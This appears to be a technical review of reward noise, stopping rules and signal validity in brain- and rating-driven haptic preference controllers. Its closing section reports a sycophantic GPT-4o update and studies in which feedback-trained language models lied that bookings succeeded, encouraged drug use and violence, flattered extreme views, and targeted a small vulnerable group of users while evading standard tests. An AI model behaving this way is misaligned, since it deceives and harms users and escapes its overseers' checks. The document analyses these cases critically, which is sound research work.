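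The main evidence that the agent handles noise better than the staircase is that a larger share of noticed distortions were above its threshold. But the agent's threshold was also lower, which leaves fewer noticed distortions below it whether or not voting helped, as Porssut and colleagues mention. A better test would flip 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of simulated answers and run the agent with and without voting at each level.

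Gehrke and colleagues left out the voting when they adapted this agent for *Neuroadaptive haptics*. Their best reason is that unadjusted rewards worked better in preliminary tests. I would expect this with a continuous slider, because a user may never give exactly the same rating twice, which would leave the vote without a most common rating to choose.

They also argue that the agent's exploration already averages out moderate noise, and that the agent reached a stable result without voting. But the value update does the averaging, and exploration only supplies new readings. A stable result can also be wrong, as it was in most of the touch controller's runs. The journal version keeps this argument even though it attributes the poor performance to noisy rewards. Voting probably wouldn't have helped, but the noise may still have done harm.

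### Confidence thresholds

Another filter ignores readings that the decoder is unsure about. Take the decoder from the earlier drift example, whose scores average −1 for correct trials and +1 for errors, with a standard deviation of 1. The controller could discard any score close to zero:

| Discarded scores | Share of trials lost | Wrong readings among the rest | Information per trial played |
|---|---|---|---|
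| None | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Within 0.5 of zero | 24% | 9% | 110% |
| Within 1 of zero | 48% | 4% | 93% |

The cautious threshold in the last row gives the most accurate readings, but it provides less information than no threshold because it discards nearly half of the trials. The best threshold here gains only about 10%. Using the score as a graded reward would gain about 7% without discarding any trials, because scores near the middle have little effect on the comparison between settings.

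A threshold can also introduce bias. Suppose half of a setting's grabs are good, and the bad ones cause only a weak error response. If the controller discards 10% of the good grabs and 50% of the bad ones, 64% of the remaining grabs are good. A mildly annoying setting would benefit more than a very annoying one.

Iwane and colleagues had to choose a threshold for the decoders that monitored a whole movement. These decoders calculated a probability of error 32 times a second and reported an error if the highest value exceeded the threshold. Each calculation adds a chance of a false alarm. If 20 readings were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of good movements would trigger at least one false alarm. Neighbouring readings overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but a threshold that suits a single reading is usually too low for the highest of many.

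For personal decoders, the researchers chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes in calibration. Because two-thirds of the calibration movements had no distortion, this choice tends to favour avoiding false alarms over catching errors. The best balance may differ once the agent is testing mostly distorted movements. For the general decoder, they estimated each new user's threshold from four undistorted practice movements, which is quick but gives only a rough idea of the person's normal range.

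### Rejecting and clipping bad recordings

Researchers often discard the trials most disturbed by blinks and muscle movements. Before training their decoder, Gehrke and colleagues used software to remove trials with extreme voltages. They also removed trials on which the participant placed the object unusually accurately or inaccurately. They report removing an average of 16.1 of each participant's 140 trials, or 11.5%.

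The description of the live system doesn't mention filtering out bad recordings. If the controller used every recording, the decoder had to handle disturbances that were absent from its training data. Suppose readings from 11.5% of live trials are pure chance and the rest have 70% balanced accuracy. The controller then needs 8.0 times as many trials as it would without errors. If it could identify and skip the bad recordings, it would need 7.1 times as many, including the skipped trials.

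When the controller skips a trial, it should leave the value estimate unchanged. If it instead enters a neutral reward of 0.5 for one trial in eight, it will estimate a setting worth 0.80 at about 0.76. Rejecting trials also causes bias if the disturbance is a reaction to the setting. A user who flinches at an unpleasant vibration may contaminate the recording, and the filter then removes the trials that would have lowered that setting's estimate the most.

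Iwane and colleagues restarted a trial if the person moved their eyes or neck too much. This takes extra time, but the agent still gets a reading for every distortion it tests. They also had people blink and roll their eyes for 90 seconds beforehand, so that software could learn to subtract eye movements from the brain recording. But people had to keep their eyes on a cross and their head still, which the researchers acknowledge is far from normal use of virtual reality.

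*Clipping* limits how far a single bad reading can move an estimate. The touch controller's software rescaled scores so that, among calibration trials held back from training, the 5th percentile became 0 and the 95th became 1. It then changed any live score below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Suppose vibration has an estimate of 0.70, α is 0.5, and a loose electrode produces a score of 5. Clipping that score to 1 raises the estimate to 0.85 instead of 2.85.

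The limits are uncertain because the held-back fifth contained only about 25 scores after trials were rejected, which puts the 5th percentile close to the second-lowest score. Clipping also discards any difference beyond the limits. If drift pushes most scores above the upper limit, every setting gets a reward of 1 on most trials and the controller can no longer tell the settings apart.

### The altered update in the touch experiment

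Instead of adding a separate filter, Gehrke and colleagues changed the value update. Their formula subtracts 0.95 times the highest current estimate from each reward:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward − 0.95 × highest Q)

All four estimates start at 1, and α starts at 0.5. The researchers say this version converged faster and more reliably in their tests. They suspect that referring to the highest estimate reduces the effect of noise.

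The formula gives a noisy reward the same weight as the standard update does. If a rating is 0.2 too high and α is 0.5, the error raises the new estimate by 0.1 in both. The amount subtracted is a shared baseline, because it would have been the same whichever setting the controller had just played.

It does make the leading setting's estimate steadier, because a high estimate increases the next subtraction. If α is fixed at 0.5 and the leader stays ahead, the noise variance in its estimate falls from 33% to 25% of the variance of a single reward. But the subtraction also carries the leader's noise into the other settings' estimates. If the controller plays the leader between tests of another setting, the noise variance in that setting's estimate rises from 33% to 41%. The controller chooses by comparing the two estimates, and the noise variance of their difference falls only from 67% under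 the standard update to 66%.

The baseline also changes during the session, so the same reward can have very different effects. Suppose the user gives two settings an equal rating of 0.6:

| Highest estimate at the time | Amount subtracted | Target for the new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.95 | −0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

The setting tested later gets a target 0.57 higher. Because every estimate starts at 1, the highest one stays at 1 until the controller has tried all four settings. If the controller plays one setting repeatedly during this time, that setting's estimate falls even if the user loves it.

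For example, the controller's estimate for a setting rated 0.9 three times in a row drops from 1 to 0.475, then 0.213, then 0.081. If the controller then tries the last untested setting and the user gives it a poor rating of 0.3, that setting's estimate is 0.175, which is higher than the estimate for the setting with three excellent ratings.

This could happen often. If the controller picks at random, there is a 49% chance that at least one setting is still untested after seven trials. At least one of the others must then have had three or more trials. The true figure is a little lower, because the controller picks entirely at random only at the start, and its non-random picks go to untested settings first. One more trial of the excellent setting would repair most of the damage, since the amount subtracted would be much smaller. But except when it picks at random, the controller would choose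 the poor setting first.

Smaller changes in the baseline can also matter later. If sound is worth 0.8 and vibration 0.7, vibration gets the higher target whenever the highest estimate has fallen by more than 0.105 since the last test of sound. With α at 0.5, the leader's estimate is roughly half of its latest reward, so noise alone makes the baseline vary by about 0.2 if decoded scores have the standard deviation of 0.4 assumed earlier.

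The update would do no harm if the controller kept testing every setting and the baseline stabilised. The leader's estimate would then settle at its average reward divided by 1.95, and the differences between estimates would equal the differences between average rewards. The estimates are unlikely to reach that point in a run of 25 to 30 trials with a falling learning rate. Gehrke and colleagues warn that their formula might favour settings that had high estimates in the past, but the larger risk is that it favours those tested after the highest estimate has fallen. Replacing 0.95 with 0 would restore the standard update and remove the problem.

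Nobody has published a comparison of the two updates on this experiment's data. Faster convergence in preliminary tests isn't enough to justify the new update.

### Why filtering can't remove bias or drift

All of these filters work only with the readings they receive, and the same readings can come from users with opposite preferences. Suppose sound earns an average reward of 0.62 and vibration 0.68:

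| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Grabs that are good with sound | 80% | 80% |
| Grabs that are good with vibration | 70% | 95% |
| Errors with sound | 30% false alarms, 30% misses | 30% false alarms, 30% misses |
| Errors with vibration | 20% false alarms, 40% misses | 30% false alarms, 30% misses |
| Average reward for vibration | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.68 | 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68 |

User A prefers sound and user B prefers vibration, but their readings follow the same pattern. Any rule that uses only the readings will make the same choice for both users, so it will be wrong for one of them. Wang, Liu and Li cite a similar, general proof by Everitt and colleagues that any agent can be misled if nothing is known about how its rewards are corrupted.

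Their experiments support the point. In the pole-balancing task, agents that averaged the noisy rewards without correcting them generally failed to learn the best behaviour, because the average was itself wrong. Averaging the corrected rewards did help in several cases.

Drift causes the same problem over time. If vibration's average reward rises from 0.58 to 0.66, the controller should respond if the user has grown to like vibration, but not if the rise comes from drying electrode gel. Changing the filter's speed changes how quickly the controller responds, but doesn't separate the two causes.

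Telling them apart requires outside information, such as ratings. A designer could use ratings to measure the decoder's errors for each setting and then correct the rewards. But the user would have to rate about 525 vibrating grabs to measure the bias for vibration with a standard error of 0.02, which is half the gap between sound and vibration in the noisy rewards. Ten ratings of each setting would usually be enough to rank sound and vibration directly, if the ratings are as consistent as in Yu and colleagues' robot study.

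## When the agent should stop searching

Extra ratings take up the user's time, so the controller needs a *stopping rule*, the condition for ending the search and keeping one setting. If it stops too early, it may keep a worse setting that happened to get high ratings. Suppose sound is worth 0.8 to the user and vibration 0.7, and individual ratings vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.25. Vibration has the higher average 34% of the time after two ratings of each, and still 23% of the time after seven of each.

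If the controller stops too late, the user gets tired, ratings and brain signals drift, and the user more often has to feel settings they dislike. *ProVoice* (2026), a study of voice assistants in cars, gave people 13 or 15 rounds per condition, arguing that longer sequences tire people and make their ratings less reliable, while shorter ones may teach the model too little.

A rough estimate from the touch experiment suggests that, in a session of that length, stopping too early is a bigger risk than drift. Over the 140 calibration trials, ratings of the plain setting rose by about 0.05 more than ratings of vibration. If trials were spread evenly, this drift would shift the gap between the average ratings by only 0.005 over the first 28 trials and 0.025 over all 140. Random error in the gap would be larger, with a standard deviation of 0.13 after 28 trials and 0.06 after 140. However, uneven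 sampling would make the drift more harmful, and nobody measured how much the decoder drifted.

### Stopping when the choice stops changing

The touch controller and the virtual-arm agent both stop when something stays the same for long enough:

| | Touch controller | Virtual-arm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 4 | 17 |
| What has to stay the same | The setting it plays | The distortion with the highest estimate |
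| For how long | 5 trials | 15 trials, counted from trial 35 |
| Earliest possible stop | Trial 5 | About trial 50 |
| Maximum length | None described | 100 trials |

Gehrke and colleagues chose five in a row after pilot experiments. They wanted reasonable confidence that the controller had settled, while keeping the session short enough to prevent fatigue. They also expected the rule to keep a brief fluctuation or a single odd rating from ending the search. They didn't tell participants about the rule, and they acknowledge that people may have been confused or frustrated when they saw no pattern in the controller's choices.

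Porssut and colleagues give a different reason for their rule. The agent only needs to find the best option, and the option with the highest estimate stops changing long before all the estimates settle. This is sensible, but an option can also stay on top because the agent has stopped testing the others. By trial 35, the agent has tried each distortion about twice on average. With real people, it had to stop by trial 100, well short of the 150 to 200 trials it needed in simulations. A follow-up experiment with brain signals raised this limit to 200.

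The staircase method in the same study had a more cautious rule. Each person went through four staircases at once, and each staircase ended after seven changes of direction or 20 trials. A staircase that reached 20 trials without seven changes counted as a failure. The researchers discarded 22 staircases for this reason, about a quarter of the total. The touch controller always ends with a winner, so it never counts a search as failed.

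### What five in a row measures

The touch controller's settings may have determined when it stopped, almost regardless of what users felt. The probability of a random pick, ε, starts at 1 and falls by log₁₀(t + 1)/20 after trial t, twice as fast as the learning rate α. If the reductions add up, ε reaches its minimum at the same time as α, after about 22 trials:

| Trials completed | ε | α | Chance of picking the leading setting |
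|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 50% |
| 15 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 94% |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 99% |

From then on, the controller almost always plays the leading setting, and rewards hardly affect the estimates. A user could rate the leader 0 five times in a row and it would still lead. If the same setting led from the start, half of all runs would end by trial 21 and 99% by trial 26. In practice the lead changes while α is still large, so runs should end a little later. This fits the 25 to 30 trials that Gehrke and colleagues report for several runs with both ratings and brain signals.

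The exploration bonus can delay the stop because the leader's bonus shrinks each time the controller tries it. If the controller has tried the leader six times and a rival five times, trying the leader four more times cuts its advantage by about 0.03. The controller can therefore alternate for a long time between two settings with nearly equal estimates. Such near-ties, along with early runs that happen by chance, could explain why the number of trials varied so much between people.

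This explanation is an inference from the published formulas, which are the same in the preprint and the journal article. The formulas could also mean that the controller always subtracts from the starting values of 1 and 0.5, but the reported run lengths rule out that reading unless the software differed from the formulas. Under that reading, ε would still be about 0.93 after 28 trials, and it would take more than 200 trials on average to get the same choice five times in a row.

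The virtual-arm experiments give a reason for caution. The touch controller's software was based on theirs. Under the same reading of the schedule, the estimates in those experiments would hardly change after trial 22, and nearly every session should have stopped at about trial 50. In the follow-up with brain signals, sessions averaged 70 to 84 trials, so that agent probably kept learning for longer or counted unchanged trials differently. Gehrke and colleagues say they have released their source code, which should show how the touch controller applied the schedule. Running the controller with random rewards would be an even better test. If it still stopped after 25 to 30 trials, the stopping point would reflect the schedule rather than the feedback.

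If the inference is right, any two channels would stop at about the same time, so the average difference of zero between these two channels' stopping times doesn't show how quickly either one teaches the controller. The inference would also undermine the researchers' defence of random picks, that they make the controller return to settings it has already tried often. That defence requires a fixed ε, but the researchers' ε falls to one random pick in 100 just before the run ends.

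### Stopping on evidence

Statisticians study this problem as *best-arm identification*, where an "arm" is an option in a bandit problem. The agent tries to find the best option rather than to collect as much reward as possible along the way. *Open Problem* (2023) divides such an agent into three rules: which option to sample next, when to stop, and which option to name as best. In the *fixed-confidence* version, the designer chooses an acceptable error rate δ, such as 5%, and the agent continues until it can meet that rate. In the *fixed-budget* version, the designer chooses the number of trials, and the agent makes the error rate as low as it can.

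*Successive elimination* is the simplest fixed-confidence method. The agent plays every remaining option once per round, drops any option that is clearly worse than the leader, and stops when one is left. "Clearly worse" means that the two averages differ by more than twice a safety margin. One margin that guarantees the error rate for K options after n rounds is:

margin = σ × √(2 ln(π²Kn²/(3δ)) / n)

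Here σ is the standard deviation of single ratings. With four settings, σ at 0.25 and δ at 5%, the margin after seven rounds is 0.41, so a setting has to be 0.82 behind the leader to drop out. A setting that is really 0.4 worse than the best would typically last about 40 rounds. The margin is cautious because it has to hold for all settings and all rounds at once.

*Track-and-Stop* uses trials more efficiently. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, designed it to play each option in the proportions that make a wrong decision least likely. It estimates these proportions from the averages so far, but also forces itself to keep exploring every option. To decide when to stop, it compares the leader with each rival:

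evidence = N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂) × (difference between the averages)² / (2σ²)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of trials with the two options. The agent stops when the evidence against every rival exceeds a threshold of at least ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 for an error rate δ of 5%. In practice the threshold has to be somewhat higher, because an agent that checks after every trial has many chances to stop on the wrong option.

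The controller picks the option with the highest estimate, so the fifth pick in a row may only repeat the information behind the first. Five picks in a row are therefore not evidence that the option is the best one. The evidence formula instead uses how large the option's lead is, how noisy the ratings are and how many ratings there have been.

### How many trials a gap of 0.1 needs

A session of 28 trials gives each of the four touch settings about seven trials. If sound averages 0.8 and vibration 0.7 after seven ratings each, and σ is 0.25, the evidence is 3.5 × 0.01/0.125 = 0.28, less than a tenth of the 3.0 threshold. If the averages stay 0.1 apart, the evidence reaches the threshold only after 75 ratings of each.

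A better algorithm couldn't reduce this number by much. Garivier and Kaufmann proved a lower limit on the average number of trials for any method that keeps its error rate below δ whatever the true values are. For two options with a true gap of Δ, the limit is:

average trials ≥ (8σ²/Δ²) × (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ)

In this example, that is 50 × 2.65 = 133 trials, or about 66 of each setting. If a designer knew that the gap was 0.1, 34 ratings of each would be enough to rank the settings correctly 95% of the time. The limit is higher because the agent doesn't know the gap and must also rank the settings correctly when the gap is smaller.

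With four settings, three of them 0.1 worse than the favourite, the limit rises to 247 trials, or 29 minutes if a grab takes three seconds and a rating four. Gehrke and colleagues warn that people's mental state may change significantly in sessions longer than ten minutes, which is enough time for about 85 rated grabs. After 28 trials split evenly among the four settings, the favourite would have the highest average 57% of the time. Even without drift or a flawed update, it is therefore not surprising that the controller in the touch experiment ended on the right setting in only 5 of 16 runs.

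The required number of trials depends heavily on the noise in the feedback channel:

| Standard deviation of a single reward | Trials of each setting to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.15 (consistent ratings) | 27 |
| 0.25 | 75 |
| 0.40 (noisy decoder) | 192 |

An evidence-based rule automatically allows more trials for a noisier channel, as long as the designer measures its noise. The five-in-a-row rule doesn't make this adjustment, so it probably puts the noisier channel at a disadvantage. A fair comparison of ratings and brain signals could let both controllers continue until they reach the same confidence, instead of giving them the same number of trials.

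According to *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), the number of trials grows with ln(1/δ), where δ is the error rate, so reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.5% takes only about 77% more trials. If the gap between the settings is half as large, the agent needs four times as many trials.

### Choosing the options

A designer can shorten the search by offering fewer settings, but how much depends on which ones they remove. Kaufmann, in *Optimal Best Arm Identification*, summarises earlier methods whose number of trials grows with the sum of 1/gap² over the options, where the gap is the difference in value between an option and the best one, and the smallest gap is counted twice. If the four settings are worth 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, removing the two worst reduces this sum by only 8%.

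Garivier and Kaufmann's formula gives a similar result, with a limit of about 139 trials for these four settings, of which the two worst take only six. Removing settings that users clearly dislike therefore saves very few trials if the controller samples well. Removing one of two similar settings saves many more, and the user loses little if they can hardly tell the two apart.

The designer can also start with settings that feel very different from one another. If the favourite leads all three others by 0.3, the limit for four settings falls from 247 trials to 27, about the length of a real session. If a user turns out to like strong vibration, the controller could test finer variations of it another day.

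Comparing each new setting with the last one could also save trials. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does this for things that are expensive to produce, such as avocado toast made to different recipes. The usual method needs two new slices for every comparison, but here the person compares one new slice with one they have already tried. The method also allows for the person having no preference. If the touch controller's user compared each grab with the one before, every grab after the first would produce an answer, instead of every second one.

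### Learning from other users

*Bayesian optimization* keeps a statistical model of how good each setting is and uses it to choose what to try next. It usually starts with no information about the user, so it has to explore at random. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) aims to shorten this random exploration by learning from simulated users first.

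Whether this helps depends on how much real users differ. Suppose different people's opinions of a setting have a standard deviation of τ. Under standard assumptions, knowing the average opinion is as informative as σ²/τ² ratings of that setting. If σ is 0.25, that equals about 1.6 ratings when τ is 0.2 and 25 ratings when τ is 0.05. Data from other users therefore saves the most time when people have similar tastes, which is also when personalization helps least. It can still provide a good starting point, which for the touch controller would be vibration because it had the highest average rating.

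### Accepting a setting that is good enough

A search that must identify a single best setting may never stop if two settings are equally good. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (Truong, 2025) changes the stopping rule of Track-and-Stop so that the algorithm works efficiently when several options tie for best.

Exact ties are rare, but differences too small to matter are more common. The controller could stop once it has enough evidence that its chosen setting is worse than the best by no more than a set margin. For two settings, the evidence formula then uses the gap plus the margin instead of the gap alone. With a gap of 0.1, each setting needs about 75 trials without a margin, about 19 with a margin of 0.1, and about eight with a margin of 0.2.

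A designer could choose the margin by asking people to compare unlabeled settings and finding the smallest difference they reliably care about. *On the complexity of All ε-Best Arms Identification* (2022) studies how to find every option within that margin of the best. For the touch controller, this might be more useful than finding only the best setting, because switching between several good settings could keep the user from tiring of one.

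A newer stopping rule for Bayesian optimization also settles for "good enough". *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) bases the rule on how much worse the current choice could still be than the best one. In the paper's tests, the rule consistently needed fewer trials than earlier rules and found solutions at least as good. According to the paper, one earlier rule can stop while the chosen option is still far from the best. But the tests measured savings in evaluations, and a person's answers can change as they get tired.

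*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) measures progress by how well a model predicts comparisons it hasn't seen, and counts the queries needed to reduce the error to 10%. Some simulated runs hadn't reached 10% after 1,000 queries. The paper limits the number of queries mainly because a person in a real experiment has to physically experience each one. For the touch controller, predicting new ratings would be a useful check, but if two settings are nearly equal, the controller could predict ratings well without identifying the better one.

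### Letting the user end the search

The user may know that a setting is good enough long before the controller can detect it. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six interfaces for collecting opinions on text summaries and image colours with 360 people. Each had an "I'm satisfied" button and an "I don't know" answer. Ou and colleagues recommend having people rank several options at once and show how far apart they are. This method suits pictures on a screen better than vibrations, which people must feel one after another and remember.

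An "I'm satisfied" button would work well for the touch controller, but the controller should play every setting at least once or twice before offering it. Otherwise, a user who likes the first vibration may press the button before trying sound and vibration together, which they might have liked more.

When people stop searching is also informative. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) measures how soon a user finds a satisfactory option relative to the total number of interactions. If someone finds one in round 5 but continues until round 20, they may not trust the system to have shown the best options. Stopping early counts as a sign of confidence under this measure, but tired or bored users also stop early, so a designer would need to ask users why they stopped.

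### Stopping without a winner

A controller that reaches its time limit without enough evidence should report that it is undecided. With a threshold of 3.0 and seven ratings for each of two settings whose true gap is 0.1, the controller would be undecided 95% of the time. When it did name a winner, it would be right about 98% of the time. If it always chose the setting with the higher average rating, it would be right 77% of the time.

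If no setting is clearly best, the controller can provisionally use the one that is ahead, or let the user feel the top two again and choose. If the user answers "I don't know", either setting will do. The controller could also continue the search during normal use, occasionally trying another setting, so that no single session has to be long.

### Starting again when preferences change

Ou and colleagues point out that preference-based optimization methods usually assume a fixed goal, but people can change their goals during the process. A user's favourite vibration may become annoying after an hour, or the user may start a task that needs quiet. The final choice therefore shouldn't be permanent, and the simplest way to let users change it is a button that restarts the search.

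The controller could also look for changes itself. It could compare the average of the last ten ratings of the favourite with a well-established earlier average, and restart if the average has fallen by more than 0.1. With σ at 0.25, it would detect a real fall of 0.2 about 90% of the time, but would restart needlessly in about 10% of checks. With 20 ratings, the figures become 96% and 4%, but the user has to put up with the unwanted setting for longer.

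Brain signals have an advantage here because the decoder can keep running after the search ends without asking the user anything. A fall in its scores may only mean that the electrodes have shifted, so the controller should ask for a few ratings before it restarts the search. It also has to raise its learning rate again, because with α at 0.001, an estimate would need almost 700 more trials of the same setting to move halfway to the user's new opinion.

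## Whether either signal shows what the person wants

The controller may end up on a setting the user doesn't want if the reward measures something else, such as how surprising or how realistic a setting felt. This can happen even if the decoder classifies every brain response correctly and the user rates every grab with perfect consistency. More trials then strengthen the evidence for the wrong setting instead of correcting the error.

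### Surprise and dislike

Researchers often define the error-related potential in terms of what the person expects rather than what the person dislikes. In *Error-related potentials*, Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues (2022) describe interaction errors as cases where the machine's feedback isn't what the person expected. *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* attributes the potential to either perceived wrongdoing or an unexpected event.

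In many experiments, the agent's mistakes are also rare. The robot that learned gestures made deliberate mistakes in only 40 of its 360 calibration movements, so a decoder that detected only rarity could have looked just as accurate as one that detected mistakes.

Gambling experiments can separate surprise from dislike. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects "more or less" prediction error*, measured a closely related response, a dip in brain voltage about 250 milliseconds after a person sees a result. Fifteen people saw the odds on a pie chart and then the outcome. In some trials they could win money or nothing, and in others they could lose money or lose nothing. Losing nothing caused a deeper dip than losing money, the reverse of what would be expected if the dip measured dislike. Rare outcomes also caused deeper dips than frequent ones.

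Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, cite a similar result for pain, in which unexpectedly omitting an electric shock caused a deeper dip than unexpectedly delivering one. But they found no surprise signal in their own brain scans of the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers usually consider the source of the dip.

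Other evidence suggests that the response also depends on whether the outcome is good or bad. In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement*, the word "wrong" caused a deeper dip than "correct", and this difference was larger than the effect of expectation. Stewardson and Sambrook (2021), in *Reward prediction error in the ERP following unconditioned aversive stimuli*, describe the theory behind this view, that the response carries a *reward prediction error*, the amount by which an outcome is better or worse than expected.

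The touch controller has a problem under either theory. Suppose a user expects a value of 0.5 from a setting they haven't felt before, and comes to expect its true value once they know it:

| Experience | Value to the user | Expected value | Size of the surprise | Reward prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant surprise | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Unpleasant surprise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
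| Familiar favourite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar annoyance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If the decoder detects only surprise, the controller punishes the pleasant surprise more than the unpleasant one. The controller responds correctly to both if the decoder detects a reward prediction error. But neither signal distinguishes familiar things the person likes from familiar things they dislike.

The controller also affects what the user expects. During calibration in *Neuroadaptive haptics*, each setting came up equally often, but once a controller starts to favour one setting, it plays that setting on most trials. In Huang and Yu's experiment, the voltage differed by 1.25 microvolts between outcomes with a 30% and a 70% chance, compared with 1.75 microvolts between a win or loss and receiving nothing. If the touch decoder is similarly sensitive to frequency, a mediocre setting could score better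 just because the controller plays it often, and the controller would then play it even more.

A decoder fitted to ratings may pick up more than surprise. The decoder in *Neuroadaptive haptics* relied most on the period from 400 to 550 milliseconds after the grab, which is later than the dip. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that this reflects a later stage of appraisal. But they designed their system to find the setting that best fits the user's expectations, which isn't necessarily the one the user likes most. A designer could check for this by presenting a setting the user likes on 10% of trials and one they dislike on 70%, then swapping the frequencies. If the decoder's scores follow the frequencies, it isn't measuring preference.

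### What a decoder inherits from ratings

Random errors in the ratings do less harm to a decoder than one might expect. Suppose a share ρ of the training labels is wrong, independently of the recording. For any brain response, the chance of a "match" label is then:

chance of a "match" label = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true chance of a match

If the true chance of a match is 50%, the formula also gives 50%, so the dividing line between "match" and "mismatch" does not move. With enough examples, the decoder can therefore become more consistent than the ratings it learned from. If 14% of labels are wrong, roughly the error rate in the two-button ratings of the robot arm, the decoder needs 1/0.72² = 1.9 times as many examples as it would with perfect labels. At that error rate, the 124 or so calibration trials left per person in the touch experiment would be about as informative as 64 perfectly labeled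 trials.

Wrong labels also make a decoder seem less accurate than it is. A decoder that is right 80% of the time would agree with these labels only 72% of the time, because some of its apparent mistakes are errors in the ratings.

Users in the touch experiment rated realism on a slider, so someone who finds vibration realistic but irritating would rate it high, and the decoder would learn to score that irritation as a match. With more calibration, the decoder would learn this error more reliably, because consistent errors don't average out.

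Splitting the ratings at each person's median removes an error that affects every rating equally, but not one that favours a single setting. The split also labels about half of the trials "match" even when the user dislikes all four settings. A high score from the decoder therefore means only that a trial was better than the person's typical calibration trial, and the controller cannot learn that it should offer something else.

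### Brain signals that follow the stimulus

Alsuradi, Atinafu and Eid (2026) tested what happens when a decoder learns from the stimulus itself instead of from ratings. Their touch study, *Evaluating haptic experience using EEG and deep learning across multiple modalities*, used recordings from four experiments. People felt a delay in a force-feedback device, vibrations of different strengths on a fingertip, vibration patterns on a vest that conveyed urgency, or a hot or cold pad. After each trial they reported what they had felt.

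The researchers trained each decoder twice on the same kind of recording, once with the physical stimulus as the right answer and once with the person's report. They always tested it on someone whose data it hadn't seen, and scored it against the type of label it had learned from. The figures below are for the neural network that did best in most of the experiments:

| Experiment | Reports that matched the stimulus | Accuracy with stimulus labels | Accuracy with report labels |
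|---|---|---|---|
| Force-feedback delay (2 classes) | 85% | 74.6% | 62.8% |
| Fingertip vibration (3 classes) | 95% | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| Vest vibration (3 classes) | 73% | 82.9% | 60.8% |
| Temperature (4 classes) | 64% | 40.7% | 37.4% |

The brain-based models followed the stimulus more closely than the reports in every experiment, though the difference for temperature wasn't statistically significant. The gap was largest for stimuli in the middle of the range, such as the less urgent vest pattern, which people judged least consistently. (The 74.6% for delay is less impressive than it looks, because three-quarters of the trials had a delay, so always answering "delay" would score 75%.)

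Despite these results, the brain may still contain information about a person's opinion. A stimulus label means the same thing for everyone, but one person's "high urgency" may be another's "low urgency", and a decoder tested on someone outside its training data can't account for how that person uses the words. A decoder fitted to one person, like the one in the touch controller, avoids this problem. Alsuradi and colleagues recommend training the decoder on stimulus labels first, then adapting it with each user's reports.

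The first column shows, however, that the stimulus predicted people's reports better than the brain signal did. For the vest, assuming that every report matched the stimulus would have been right 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the decoder trained on reports. The same assumption also beat the decoder in the other three experiments. A controller already knows which stimulus it played, so a decoder that recognizes vibration adds no information. The signal is useful only where it distinguishes a good grab from a bad one with the same setting.

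Participants in all four experiments were also asked what they perceived, such as how strong or hot something was, but not whether they liked it.

### When the agent can win approval

The touch controller can choose among only four settings, so it has few ways to influence the signal it learns from. A chatbot can say almost anything, including things that please the user without helping them.

Ratings don't always show what people want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and started to withdraw it three days later.

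The company says that several changes, including the new reward, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. This can happen suddenly. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on thumbs-up, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs-up has 40% of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68.

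Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company gave that result more weight. The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same approval the model had learned to win. OpenAI's account was an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, which the company still considers useful. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

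Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced more extreme behaviour in simulations. They started with a language model that had been through safety training, let it talk to simulated users, and trained it to give more answers like those that earned a thumbs-up and fewer like those that earned a thumbs-down. They then repeated the cycle with the new model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

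- When a booking tool failed, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error.
- When users wanted support for drug use or violence, it learned to encourage them.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with their views, however extreme.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else. At that rate, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change.

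Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded but started talking users out of booking at all.

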